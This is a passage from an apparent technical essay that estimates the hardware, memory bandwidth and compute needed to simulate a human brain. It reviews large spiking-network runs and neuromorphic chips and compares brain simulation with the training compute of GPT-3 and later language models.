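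Zanichelli and colleagues add that event-driven methods lose some of their advantage in large, densely connected networks with high spike rates, where the program spends much of its time tracking events. Neurons would have to average 800 spikes a second, far above the average in any living brain, before a clock-driven program needed as few operations as an event-driven one. Overheads lower that threshold, but nobody has measured by how much in a detailed model of this size. Zanichelli and colleagues also note that most GPU software for brain simulation still lacks event-driven operations.

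### When bandwidth still decides the size of the machine

Arithmetic needs only a few thousand chips, so at low firing rates memory capacity alone decides how big the machine must be. At higher rates, data movement matters too. GPU memory moves data in blocks of at least 32 bytes, so reading a synapse and writing it back moves about 64 bytes. At one spike a second, 1.7 × 10^14 synapses generate 11 PB of traffic a second. About 3,200 H100s could carry that at their rated bandwidth, but chips reach that rate only when they read long, continuous stretches of memory.

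Spikes produce scattered reads instead. The program can store all the synapses from one sending neuron side by side, but the neurons they connect to are spread throughout memory. Feng and colleagues say memory is the main limit on this stage of their simulator, because each access involves little arithmetic. When they tried fetching data before the program needed it, fetching only the next synapse in the list worked best. Fetching further ahead slowed the program down because it brought in synapses not needed at that step.

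If scattered access achieves 10 to 30% of the rated bandwidth, synapse traffic needs 11,000 to 32,000 H100s at one spike a second. The 10 to 30% is a reasonable assumption, not a figure measured for brain models. The upper end is close to the 34,000 H100s needed for memory capacity. The number needed for bandwidth grows in proportion to the firing rate, so it exceeds the number needed for capacity somewhere between one and three spikes a second, well within the resting range for human cortex. Neurons in the test network of Golosio and colleagues averaged about 8 spikes a second, and at that rate a whole brain would need 87,000 to 260,000 H100s for synapse traffic alone.

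Neuron traffic is easy to overlook because the neurons take up so little memory. The program reads and rewrites their 6.9 TB at every step, which in real time comes to 138 PB a second, over twelve times the synapse traffic at one spike a second. On a machine of 34,000 H100s, each chip would hold about 200 MB of neuron data, too much for its small, fast cache. If the chips load the data from memory again for every step, moving it takes 41,000 H100s. Computing ten steps per load reduces that to 4,100, provided that the connection delays allow it.

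| Number of H100s needed in real time | Clock-driven | Event-driven, 1 spike/s | Event-driven, 4 spikes/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 210,000 | 4,700 | 5,400 |
| Memory capacity, 16 bytes per synapse | 34,000 | 34,000 | 34,000 |
| Bandwidth for synapses | 8.1 million | 11,000–32,000 | 43,000–130,000 |
| Bandwidth for neurons | 41,000 | 4,100–41,000 | 4,100–41,000 |

Therefore, 10,000 to 40,000 H100s is a fair estimate for an event-driven simulation in which neurons fire about once a second. The low end assumes compressed synapses. The estimate is too low if neurons fire four times a second, unless the programmer makes memory access much less scattered.

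Scattered access can also cause errors. A GPU runs thousands of threads of a program at the same time, and two spikes may reach the same neuron in the same step. If two threads both read the neuron's total, add their own contributions and write the results back, the second write erases the first. The usual remedy is to lock the total while one thread uses it, which makes the others wait. Feng and colleagues instead give each thread its own set of receiving neurons. Every thread scans all the incoming spikes but handles only the synapses that lead to its own neurons, so no two threads write to the same place.

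### Sending spikes between chips

Spikes also have to travel between chips. The amount of data is modest, but it comes in very small pieces. An average neuron has about 2,000 outgoing synapses. If a programmer scattered the brain's neurons at random over 34,000 chips, nearly all of those synapses would be on different chips. At one spike a second per neuron, each chip would have to send about 15 spikes to every other chip in each 0.1-millisecond step. At 4 bytes per spike, each chip would send about 34,000 messages of 60 bytes per step.

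Supercomputer networks carry small messages inefficiently. According to Feng and colleagues, links approach full speed only with packets of roughly 4 to 8 kilobytes, while the spike messages in their whole-brain model averaged 357 bytes. If a link needs 8-kilobyte packets to run at full speed, messages of that size would use about 4.4% of its bandwidth. Golosio and colleagues likewise regard spike communication between nodes (the individual computers in a cluster) as the main bottleneck in large simulations of point neurons.

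The most basic way to reduce the data sent between chips is to send each spike once per chip instead of once per synapse. In the GPU version of NEST, every chip keeps a list of stand-ins for the neurons on other chips that connect to its own. When one of those neurons fires, its chip sends a single number, the stand-in's position in the list. The receiving chip looks up that position and passes the spike on through its local synapses. Both chips build matching lists from the same random-number seed, so they never have to exchange them.

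The best way for chips to exchange spikes depends on the simulated brain's wiring. Chips can send messages directly to one another, which suits a brain divided into regions with uneven connections. Golosio and colleagues used this method for a model of 32 areas of macaque cortex. Alternatively, all the chips in a group can share their spikes in one collective exchange. This is efficient when the traffic is even, but each chip has to filter out many spikes it doesn't need.

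Feng and colleagues send spikes only to the processors that need them, through relays that merge messages going the same way into larger packets. Their program also uses connection delays, which averaged 76 steps in their model. It sends spikes due immediately first. It sends the others before they are due, whenever the network has room, and they wait at their destination until the right step. The simulator ran 59 to 262% faster overall than with collective exchange.

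Putting neighbouring neurons on the same chip would also keep much of the traffic off the network, because most connections in the cortex are short. But some regions are far more active and better connected than others, and the chips that simulate them can delay all the others.

### How fast the model could run

A simulated brain might be more useful if it ran faster than a real one. To run at ten times real time, the machine must finish each 0.1-millisecond step in 10 microseconds. Each step depends on the last, so the steps must run in sequence, and the time each one takes limits the simulation's speed.

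Estimated from arithmetic alone, that ceiling is near five times real time. With 20,000 H100s, each chip must update 4.3 million neurons per step, which takes about 11 microseconds in 16-bit arithmetic. At five times real time, a step lasts 20 microseconds, which leaves 9 for everything else. At ten times real time, a step lasts only 10 microseconds, which is too short for the arithmetic.

Memory traffic considerably lowers the maximum simulation speed. On 34,000 H100s, with each neuron firing once a second, moving the synapse data for one step takes 32 to 96 microseconds. Moving the neuron data adds another 12, even if each visit to a neuron's data covers ten steps. Each step therefore takes 44 to 108 microseconds, so the model would run at between slightly below real time and just over twice real time. Running at five times real time would require roughly 75,000 to 180,000 H100s, mostly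 for their memory bandwidth rather than their arithmetic or memory capacity.

Adding chips speeds up a simulation only until the network becomes the limit. On LineShine, the Chinese supercomputer that Feng and colleagues used, a message takes 1.07 microseconds to cross a single link. In a simulation running at 100 times real time, each step lasts 1 microsecond, so a spike could not reach a neighbouring node before the next step began.

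Only spikes with a delay of one step have to arrive that quickly. If every connection between chips had a delay of at least ten steps, the chips could exchange spikes once every ten steps and have ten times as long to do it. The time available therefore depends on the shortest delay on any connection between chips. In the model of Feng and colleagues, that was one step, although the average was 76. Keeping closely connected neurons on the same chip would remove many of the shortest delays from the network, but some of the few million neurons on a chip will always have close neighbours on other chips.

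### Regenerating synapses instead of storing them

The largest saving in memory comes from regenerating synapses as needed instead of storing them. Many brain-sized models draw their connections at random from statistical rules. A computer's random numbers come from a formula that always produces the same sequence from the same starting value, or seed. If the program derives the seed from the sending neuron's identity, it can regenerate the same synapses, with the same targets, strengths and delays, each time that neuron fires, then discard them.

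Feng and colleagues reduced memory use to 21.8% of the original in this way, with a negligible effect on running time. If a detailed whole-brain model shrank by the same proportion, it would need about 7,400 H100s instead of 34,000. The chip also avoids reading the synapses from memory, where bandwidth is scarce, by using arithmetic capacity that would otherwise go unused.

Some of the largest models depend on memory savings of this kind. The human-scale run on 14,000 GPUs simulated 47.8 trillion synapses with 16 GB of memory per GPU, or less than 5 bytes per synapse. It was part of the Digital Brain project, which Golosio and colleagues describe as simulating its networks without storing information about individual synapses.

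A network with regenerated synapses cannot learn, because the formula gives each synapse the same strength every time. The program can still simulate short-term dynamics by storing their variables with the sending neuron, but it has nowhere to store lasting changes.

Regeneration also cannot copy a particular person's brain, because growth and experience shape its wiring and no short formula will reproduce it synapse by synapse. An emulation built from a real wiring map would have to store that map, so the memory figures for regeneration apply only to models with statistical wiring.

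### What learning adds

Long-term plasticity, which the detailed scenario leaves out, needs extra memory more than extra arithmetic. Simulating a synapse that learns may require storing its calcium level, a slower trace of recent activity, and markers that show whether a change is temporary or permanent. Four more 32-bit numbers would double the memory per synapse to 32 bytes. The whole brain would then need 5.4 PB, which would fill the memory of 68,000 H100s.

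Lower precision helps less here than elsewhere, because rounding to 16 bits can erase the tiny changes made by single learning events. If the four new numbers stay at 32 bits and only the original variables are stored at lower precision, the model still needs 55,000 H100s.

The extra arithmetic depends on the learning rule. Spike-timing-dependent plasticity, which compares when the sending and receiving neurons fired, fits well into an event-driven program. The program can keep a short record of each neuron's recent spikes and update a synapse when the next spike arrives there. This avoids visiting every incoming synapse each time a neuron fires, which would mean jumping around memory because the program sorts synapses by sender. With this method, the rule adds about 5% to the event-driven total, compared with 0.1% in the clock-driven version.

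Calcium-based rules can be far more demanding. Updating the calcium at every synapse in every step takes 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which cancels all the benefit of event-driven simulation. Updating it 100 times a second reduces the arithmetic to 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, but the program still has to read and rewrite a number for every synapse at each update. That traffic alone would occupy about 41,000 H100s at full bandwidth. Calcium can rise within about a millisecond, so 100 updates a second would miss the rise. Updating it 1,000 times a second would take ten times as many chips.

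These demands disappear if calcium depends only on when spikes occur, because it then follows a known curve between spikes and the program can wait until the next one to update it. They remain if calcium also depends on the changing voltage in the nearby dendrite, as it does at synapses with NMDA receptors. Simulating learning accurately in those synapses may require a machine several times larger than the same brain would need without learning.

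Feng and colleagues left plasticity out of their model because they judged the biological evidence too weak to set its parameters across the whole brain. Brains also form and remove synapses over days. To simulate this, software must insert and delete entries in enormous sorted lists as it runs, and update the matching lists on other chips. Golosio and colleagues report that such software exists for a single GPU, but they leave a multi-GPU version to future work.

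## What the largest simulations have achieved

Two teams have simulated 86 billion neurons, the usual estimate for a human brain. Both used simple integrate-and-fire neurons, and neither model could learn. The most detailed large simulation, of a mouse cortex, divided each neuron into hundreds of compartments but had only about a ten-thousandth as many neurons. No published simulation combines that detail with the size of a human brain.

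| Run | Machine | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron | Neuron model | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-scale cerebellum | K computer, 82,944 nodes | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | 80 | Integrate-and-fire | 578 |
| Digital Brain | 14,012 GPUs | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 560 | Integrate-and-fire | 65–119 |
| CerebroSim | LineShine, 18,432 nodes | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 1,200 | Integrate-and-fire | – |
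| Random network in NEST | 1,024 A100 GPUs | 230 million | 2.6 trillion | 11,250 | Point neurons | – |
| Macaque visual areas in NEST | 32 V100 GPUs | 4.1 million | 24 billion | 5,900 | Point neurons | 15 |
| Mouse cortex | Fugaku, 145,728 nodes | 9 million | 26 billion | 2,900 | Hundreds of compartments | up to 32 |

A dash marks a run without a stated slowdown.

### Human-scale networks of simple neurons

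The earliest of these runs covered only the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement and contains about 80% of the brain's neurons. *Simulation of a Human-Scale Cerebellar Network Model on the K Computer* (Yamaura, Igarashi and Yamazaki, 2020) used all of what was then Japan's flagship supercomputer. Each node simulated one square millimetre of the cerebellum's layered sheet, with about 830,000 neurons, and exchanged spikes only with the nodes simulating neighbouring squares. This arrangement works because most connections in the cerebellum are short. It suits a whole brain less well because distant regions also exchange spikes.

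The neuron count overstates the size of this run, because most cerebellar neurons have few connections and the model had only about 80 synapses per neuron. An earlier model of the cortex on the same computer had a forty-fifth as many neurons (1.51 billion) but three times as many synapses (16.8 trillion). Smaller models have run in real time. *Towards the Simulation of a Realistic Large-Scale Spiking Network* reports that a cat-scale cerebellum of more than a billion integrate-and-fire neurons did so on 1,280 PEZY-SC processors.

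The Digital Brain, the human-scale run on 14,000 GPUs, covers the cortex, cerebellum, brainstem and the regions beneath the cortex. Lu, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, distributed its neurons according to MRI scans of one of the researchers. They report slowdowns of 65, 78.8 and 118.8 at average firing rates of about 7, 15 and 30 spikes a second. Quadrupling the firing rate less than doubled the running time. A straight line through the first and last figures gives a slowdown of about 49 with no spikes, so at low firing rates the machine spent most of its time on work that it repeated at every step.

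Those steps lasted 1 millisecond, ten times longer than usual. Lu and colleagues compared them with steps of 0.001 milliseconds and found that the membrane voltages differed by about 5% over one second, and that the error tends to grow in longer runs. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, the fixed part of the running time could increase tenfold, raising the slowdown to around 500 times. The Digital Brain's advantage over the K computer may therefore come largely from its longer steps.

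Lu and colleagues report 47.8 trillion synapses, twice as many as their description of the model implies. They give each neuron 1,000 incoming synapses on average, or 100 in the cerebellum, which comes to 23.9 trillion. They may have counted each connection twice, because their excitatory and inhibitory synapses each come in a fast and a slow type. They acknowledge that a real neuron can have as many as 10,000 synapses, and attribute their lower number to limited memory and communication bandwidth.

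Feng and colleagues simulated 100 trillion synapses in 2026, the low end of the working range for a human brain. Their simulator, CerebroSim, ran on 18,432 of LineShine's 22,680 nodes. It gives connections different delays, which the Digital Brain leaves out. Feng and colleagues say the whole-brain model needs at least 4,608 nodes. Those nodes have 2.65 PB of memory in total, so CerebroSim uses at most 27 bytes per synapse, which is compatible with the 17 to 25 bytes of the GPU version of NEST. Feng and colleagues report computing times of 2,867 to 2,930 seconds but do not say how much brain time these covered, so the slowdown is unknown.

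NEST has not yet reached this size on GPUs. Golosio and colleagues' largest run simulated 2.59 trillion synapses on 1,024 GPUs of Leonardo Booster, an Italian supercomputer. From tests on a single node, they estimate that the full machine could hold 35 trillion. For JUPITER, a European supercomputer designed for 10^18 operations a second, they project 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion individually stored synapses. This would match the size of the human cortex, but they extrapolated it from memory use and did not estimate how much slower than real time the simulation would run.

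### A mouse cortex with detailed neurons

In November 2025, a team led by Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute in Seattle and Tadashi Yamazaki of the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo presented a model of the whole mouse cortex, run on Fugaku, the K computer's successor. The university's *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025) describes 86 connected regions, built from the Allen Institute's databases of cell types and connections. Arkhipov told the technology news site GeekWire that the model represents each neuron as a tree of hundreds of compartments, and that one second of brain time took no more than 32 seconds to simulate.

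To reach that speed, the team spread 9 million neurons across 145,728 nodes, which left about 62 neurons on each node, or little more than one per processor core. A K computer node handled more than 10,000 times as many simple neurons, though at an eighteenth of the speed.

A slowdown of 32 is nevertheless good for neurons this detailed. Arkhipov says that much smaller models often run thousands of times slower than real time. *Enhanced beta power emerges from simulated parkinsonian primary motor cortex*, for example, describes a model of 10,073 neurons, some with more than 700 compartments, that took about two hours per simulated second on a 64-node supercomputer, a slowdown of about 7,200. The comparison with Fugaku is not quite fair, however, because each simulation must have used only part of the 64-node machine. The researchers ran more than 100,000 simulations, which would have taken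 23 years one after another.

The mouse model is also simpler than its many compartments suggest. The team's simulator, Neulite, puts the main ion channels around the cell body and replaces the real axon, the neuron's output fibre, with a simplified one, according to its *Specifications and Limitations* page. It offers one type of synapse and places synapses at random positions that match the wiring rules. The dendrites therefore have hundreds of separate voltages but no NMDA receptors, which are one of neuroscientists' best reasons for modelling dendrites in detail.

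Arkhipov also says that a macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, could fit on the whole of Fugaku. This is plausible because the mouse run left so much memory unused on each node, but fitting a model in memory is easier than running it quickly. If running time grows in proportion to the number of neurons, simulating one second of macaque brain activity would take about six hours. At the same memory per neuron, a human brain would need at most about 14 times Fugaku's memory, or 73 PB. That would fill the memory of roughly 900,000 H100s.

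### The share of peak performance achieved

CerebroSim sustained 24.44 PFLOP/s, which is 1.1% of the peak speed of the 18,432 LineShine nodes it used. Each node has a peak of about 120.6 TFLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic, for a total of 2,220 PFLOP/s.

Most of the loss occurs inside the nodes rather than in the network between them. On 144 nodes, CerebroSim sustained 0.21 PFLOP/s, or 1.2% of their peak, almost the same share as on the full machine. Within a node, memory access is the main limit on delivering spikes. LineShine's fast memory can supply about 8 TB/s per node, so the arithmetic units must perform 15 operations per byte to reach their peak. CerebroSim performed about one operation for every six bytes that this memory could have supplied.

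The peak figure probably also includes the matrix units in each core, which are of little use for simulating a spiking network. But Feng and colleagues used them to generate the random numbers for recreating synapses.

The low share of peak is consistent with the high scaling efficiencies that Feng and colleagues report. Their weak-scaling efficiency was 91%, meaning that the running time rose only slightly when they enlarged the model and the machine together. A program can score well on this test while leaving most of every node's arithmetic capacity idle, as long as the idle share is about the same on small and large machines. The efficiency falls to 77% when the time for setting up the model and finishing the run is included.

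The other supercomputer runs were also far from peak speed. Feng and colleagues estimate that the mouse cortex simulation reached 7.31 PFLOP/s. GeekWire gives Fugaku's speed as 442 PFLOP/s, so the nodes used in the run could have delivered about 405 PFLOP/s, and the simulation achieved 1.8% of that. For the K computer, only an upper bound is possible. At its peak of 11.3 PFLOP/s, it could have performed about 9,600 operations per neuron in each 0.1-millisecond step. An integrate-and-fire neuron with 80 synapses needs a few hundred, even if the program updates every synapse at each step. The useful arithmetic was therefore at most a few percent of peak.

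These results cast doubt on the smaller machine sizes estimated on paper. A real-time, event-driven simulation of the whole brain with five-compartment neurons needs as much arithmetic as 4,700 H100s can do at peak. The estimate that 10,000 to 40,000 H100s could run it holds only if the program reaches 12 to 47% of peak. At 1 to 2% of peak, it would need about 235,000 to 470,000 chips. The actual number may lie in between, because Hodgkin-Huxley neurons do more arithmetic per byte than the simple neurons in CerebroSim, and an H100 has different strengths from LineShine's processors. But nobody has yet shown such a program running at 12% of peak on thousands of GPUs.

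### Scaling the mouse cortex to a human brain

The Fugaku run also provides a check on the operation counts. If the 7.31 PFLOP/s and the 32 seconds describe the same run, the machine performed up to 2.3 × 10^17 operations for each simulated second of mouse brain activity, or about 2.6 × 10^10 per neuron.

The real program used roughly 30 to 70 times as many operations as estimated on paper. At the rates in the detailed scenario, a neuron with 230 compartments and 2,900 synapses would need about 4 × 10^8 operations a second, even in a clock-driven program. With 1,000 compartments, it would need 9 × 10^8.

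Several things could explain the gap. NEURON, the standard program for simulating cells in detail, uses a default time step of 0.025 milliseconds, which alone would quadruple the count. Computing how fast each ion channel opens requires several exponentials, and programs that process many compartments at once often calculate values they do not use. Better software could remove some of this work, but shorter steps may be necessary for accuracy.

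Scaling by neuron count gives 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for a human brain. This is probably too high, because it treats the tiny granule cells of the cerebellum like cortical neurons. The 16 billion neurons of the human cortex alone would need about 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s, though this doesn't account for their having more synapses each than the neurons in the mouse model. These two estimates fall on either side of 10^21 FLOP/s, the corrected figure for level 5 of Sandberg and Bostrom's ladder. The agreement is partly luck, since level 5 assumes about 10,000 compartments per neuron and far fewer operations per compartment than the mouse model.

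Supplying this much general arithmetic would take 6 million to 33 million H100s running at peak speed, compared with 210,000 for the clock-driven version of the detailed scenario. A machine as fast as Fugaku, with enough memory added, would take about three and a half days to simulate one second of the whole brain, or 16 hours for the cortex alone.

### Neuromorphic machines

To reduce the movement of data, some engineers have designed chips specifically for spiking networks. These neuromorphic chips have many small cores, each with its own memory next to its arithmetic circuits. A spike travels as a short message to the cores that store its target synapses, and cores that receive no spikes use little power.

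SpiNNaker 2, from groups in Dresden and Manchester, has about 150 small general-purpose cores per chip, so programmers can write new neuron models in software. Intel's Loihi 2 uses more specialised circuits. Hala Point, which Intel announced in 2024, combines 1,152 Loihi 2 chips. Intel says it has capacity for 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses and uses at most 2.6 kilowatts. In 2025, Zhejiang University introduced Darwin Monkey, a 960-chip machine which it says supports more than 2 billion neurons and 100 billion synapses at about 2 kilowatts. A brain simulation may not be able to use all of either machine's stated capacity.

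Storing a human brain's synapses would take far more of these machines than simulating its neurons. Seventy-five Hala Points would have enough neurons, but storing 1 to 1.7 × 10^14 synapses would take about 780 to 1,330 of them. Together they would have around a million chips and draw 2 to 3.5 megawatts. Even 2 megawatts is about 100,000 times what a brain uses. The 34,000 H100s needed to hold the detailed scenario draw 24 megawatts, although each synapse in that scenario has more variables than a neuromorphic chip normally stores. Darwin Monkey's figures lead to a similar result.

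Real brain wiring may need many more chips than their stated capacities imply. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) reports putting the wiring of a whole fruit fly brain, with about 50 million synapses, on twelve Loihi 2 chips. By Intel's figures, half a chip should have been enough. One difficulty is that each core has limited room for lists of incoming and outgoing connections, and some neurons have very many of both. At the fly's density, 10^14 synapses would need 24 million chips. At Hala Point's maximum of 2.3 watts per chip, they would draw 54 megawatts, more than twice as much as the H100s. Dividing the network better could recover some of the lost space.

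Specialised hardware has achieved its strongest results in speed, on small networks. *Constructive community race* (2025) reviews work on a model of the cortical microcircuit, the neurons and synapses beneath about one square millimetre of cortex at their natural density. Within a few years, different teams ran this model in real time and then faster, while reducing the energy it used. Heittmann, Psychou and colleagues (2022), in *Simulating the Cortical Microcircuit Significantly Faster Than Real Time*, used IBM's INC-3000, a cluster of FPGAs (chips whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture). Larger brain models are harder to run this fast because spikes have to cross more chips. Lu and colleagues doubt that existing neuromorphic systems are ready for human-scale models, partly because the systems are too small and partly because long-range connections are so unevenly distributed.

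### How far the models have been tested against real brains

All the large runs in the table have statistical wiring. For the Digital Brain, Lu and colleagues estimated the connections between regions from diffusion MRI, which traces bundles of fibres but does not show which way signals travel along them. They assumed that all long-range connections are excitatory, then drew individual synapses at random, so the model has the broad layout of one man's brain but not his particular synapses.

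Activity in these models resembles real activity in some respects. In the cerebellum model run on the K computer, Purkinje cells, which carry the output of the cerebellar cortex, fired 55 times a second at rest, within the range of 49 to 67 measured in rodents. Golgi cells, which inhibit the granule cells, fired 0.1 times a second, far below the 2 to 25 measured in rodents.

Lu and colleagues compared their model with fMRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. At rest, the simulated and recorded signals had an average correlation of 0.93. This shows fit rather than prediction, because the researchers had continually adjusted the synaptic strengths to follow the recording. They did the fitting on a smaller network of 200 million neurons and used the results to set the parameters of the full-size one. The scans also constrain individual neurons only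 weakly, because each of the roughly 24,000 points in a scan corresponds to about 3.6 million neurons in the full model and is measured once every 0.8 seconds. Very different patterns of spikes could therefore produce the same signal.

A visual task gave a harder test. One of the researchers lay in a scanner and rated how pleasant he found 30 pictures. The model's input came from his brain recording rather than from the pictures. The team adjusted the currents into the model's primary visual area until the activity there matched the recording, then let the signal spread through the rest of the model. The average correlation with the recorded brain activity fell to 0.53. A formula trained on the man's real brain activity then predicted his ratings from the simulated activity, with a correlation of 0.575. This is some evidence that the large-scale wiring carries signals to the right places,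 but weak evidence that the model can see or judge pictures, because both the input and the formula came from the man's own brain.

Feng and colleagues simulated a normal brain and one with epilepsy, and compared the spikes of 5,638 neurons from one part of the cortex. Excitatory neurons fired in more irregular clusters in the epileptic version, as one might expect. Feng and colleagues also acknowledge an apparent mismatch between spiking simulations and fMRI signals. The mouse model has had less testing of this kind. The video in the Allen Institute's *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* shows the model only at rest, and Arkhipov says the model lacks plasticity, neuromodulators and detailed sensory input.

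Tests of behaviour are even rarer. Yamaura and colleagues simulated the reflex that moves the eyes to follow a shifting scene. They fed a rising and falling current into the model's input neurons, and its Purkinje cells fired at rates within the range seen in animals. A real cerebellum also learns from its errors to improve this reflex, but the simulator had no plasticity, so the team left out the error signal and did not test learning.

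Smaller models have done more. *Towards a Bio-Inspired Real-Time Neuromorphic Cerebellum* lists cerebellum models that reach for targets, balance robots or learn to blink at a signal. *Embodied bidirectional simulation of a spiking cortico-basal ganglia-cerebellar-thalamic brain model* describes a spiking model on Fugaku that sent commands to another computer, where a simulated mouse pushed and pulled a lever with its forelimb. This first experiment mainly checked that the brain, body and environment programs could work together.

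## How a simulated brain compares with the training of GPT-3 and later models

Training GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP), according to OpenAI's 2020 paper on the model. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Two of them, a multiplication and an addition, help predict the next token, and the other four work out how the parameter should change. Multiplying 175 billion by 300 billion by six gives about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP.

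GPT-3's training total can be compared with a brain model's rate only over a stated length of brain time. Dividing the total by the rate gives how much brain time those operations would cover. The clock-driven version of the detailed scenario needs 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, so GPT-3's total would cover about 22,400 seconds, or six hours, of brain time.

### Later training runs

GPT-3 is no longer representative of the largest training runs. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. In September 2026 it listed the training of xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

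A newer estimate, about twice as high, puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly an octillion (10^27) operations, or about 3,000 times GPT-3's total. It comes from an October 2026 New York Times article quoted by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. The figures for the GPT series are estimates because large AI companies do not publish details of their training, as Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026) explains.

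The hardware makes a total near 10^27 operations plausible. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the run as the company's first on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. The GPUs were NVIDIA Blackwell chips, which perform 16-bit matrix operations about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. At 40% of their peak rate, 100,000 of them would perform 10^27 operations in just under four months.

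Outside estimates can still be wrong by a factor of two or three. For GPT-2, a 2019 model, Internazionale gives 5 × 10^21 FLOP and Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?* gives 2.3 × 10^21. Epoch AI puts Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, at 1.5 × 10^26 but marks the figure as speculative. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic has since said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP. Vladimir Nesov, who had guessed 3 × 10^26 for some of these models, lowered his estimate in a reply. He also pointed out that the largest Claude models may have used more, since Anthropic said only "most".

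Errors of this size matter little here, because the rates for different brain models span seven orders of magnitude.

| Brain model | FLOP/s | Brain time for GPT-3's total | For Grok 4's | For GPT-6 Astra's | One simulated year, in GPT-3 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population model | 10^15 | 10 years | 16,000 years | 32,000 years | 0.1 |
| Detailed scenario, event-driven | 3.1 × 10^17 | 12 days | 51 years | 100 years | 31 |
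| The same, with room for overheads | 10^18 | 3.6 days | 16 years | 32 years | 100 |
| Detailed scenario, clock-driven | 1.4 × 10^19 | 6 hours | 1.1 years | 2.3 years | 1,400 |
| Roadmap level 5, corrected | 10^21 | 5 minutes | 6 days | 12 days | 100,000 |
| Roadmap level 5, as printed | 10^22 | half a minute | 14 hours | 28 hours | 1 million |

By operation count alone, Astra's training would be enough to simulate a century of brain time in the event-driven detailed scenario. Simulating one year at level 5 of Sandberg and Bostrom's ladder would take as many operations as 32 Astra training runs, even with the corrected rate.

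The brain simulations run so far have used much less computing than these training runs. If CerebroSim sustained its reported 24.44 PFLOP/s for all of its roughly 2,900 seconds of computing, it performed about 7 × 10^19 operations. That is four times the figure Internazionale gives for OpenAI's 2018 model GPT-1, the first in the series, and about 1/4,400 of GPT-3's total. At the rate of the mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku, GPT-3's total would be enough to simulate at least 16 days of mouse cortex activity. If that rate is scaled up by neuron count to a whole human brain, the same total would cover less than two and a half minutes.

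These totals also leave out much of the compute used to develop a model, because Epoch AI counts only the final training run. By that measure GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 once experiments are included.

### Equal operations at unequal prices

Simulating six hours of brain activity may take as many operations as training GPT-3, but the simulation would cost far more. Training mostly uses a chip's matrix units, which a spiking simulation can hardly use. At peak speed, one H100 would take ten years to perform all of GPT-3's training operations on its matrix units, and about 150 years to perform the same number on its general units.

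The difference in price is even larger, because a brain simulation also spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. At 40% of peak matrix throughput, which is typical for large training runs, training GPT-3 would take one H100 about 25 years, or a thousand of them about nine days. At the rental price of $2.65 per GPU-hour, this would cost about $580,000.

The clock-driven simulation needs about 8.1 million H100s to run in real time. Six hours on that many chips would cost about $130 million, more than 200 times as much as the training. No vendor could supply such a machine, but the price gives a sense of how much more chip time the simulation would use than the training for the same number of operations.

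Event-driven simulation needs less computation, but GPT-3's training computation would still be enough for only 12 days of it. At the earlier estimate of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, those 12 days would cost $7 million to $30 million, or 13 to 50 times as much as the training. If the program reached only 1 to 2% of peak performance, about what CerebroSim achieved, they would cost $175 million to $350 million.

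Even for language models, a chip's peak arithmetic speed only partly predicts its performance. Epoch AI's index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when a model works through long tasks, which depends on memory, bandwidth and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. NVIDIA's newer GB300 scores eight times as high as the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, although its lead in peak 8-bit arithmetic is much smaller, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report. When Epoch AI checked the index against a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 handled only about half the predicted load.

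Numerical precision also complicates the conversion. Nesov's original guess for the Claude models was in 8-bit operations, which most recent chips perform at least twice as fast as 16-bit ones. A training total published without its precision is only a rough guide to how long the chips ran, and a poor guide to how much computing they could have done for a brain model that needs 32 bits.

### Is GPT-3's closeness to the brain a coincidence?

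In the forum post that overstated the computing needed to train GPT-3 in one second, the writer asked whether it was a coincidence that GPT-3 and a decent brain emulation need about the same amount of computing. The writer placed both between 10^15 and 10^30 FLOP/s and considered this range narrow because the possibilities extend to 10^100 and beyond. But the top of the range is a quadrillion times the bottom, and one reply pointed out that even the speeds of light and a car are within eight orders of magnitude of each other.

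Neither end of the range describes the computing power GPT-3 needs to run. The upper end comes from the mistaken training figure. The lower end, 10^15, is probably the number of operations needed to process a whole block of text. GPT-3 uses about two operations per parameter to process a token, or 3.5 × 10^11 operations per token, so the longest text it can take in at once, 2,048 tokens, needs about 7 × 10^14. That is a total for one block, and the number of operations per second depends on how quickly the model is required to process it.

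The amount of computation used to train a model is a particularly bad guide to the amount needed to run it. The computation used to train GPT-3 could run it at one token a second for about 28,000 years. Image classifiers show a similar gap. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gives the example of ResNet-152, which takes about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture and took about 10^19 FLOP to train.

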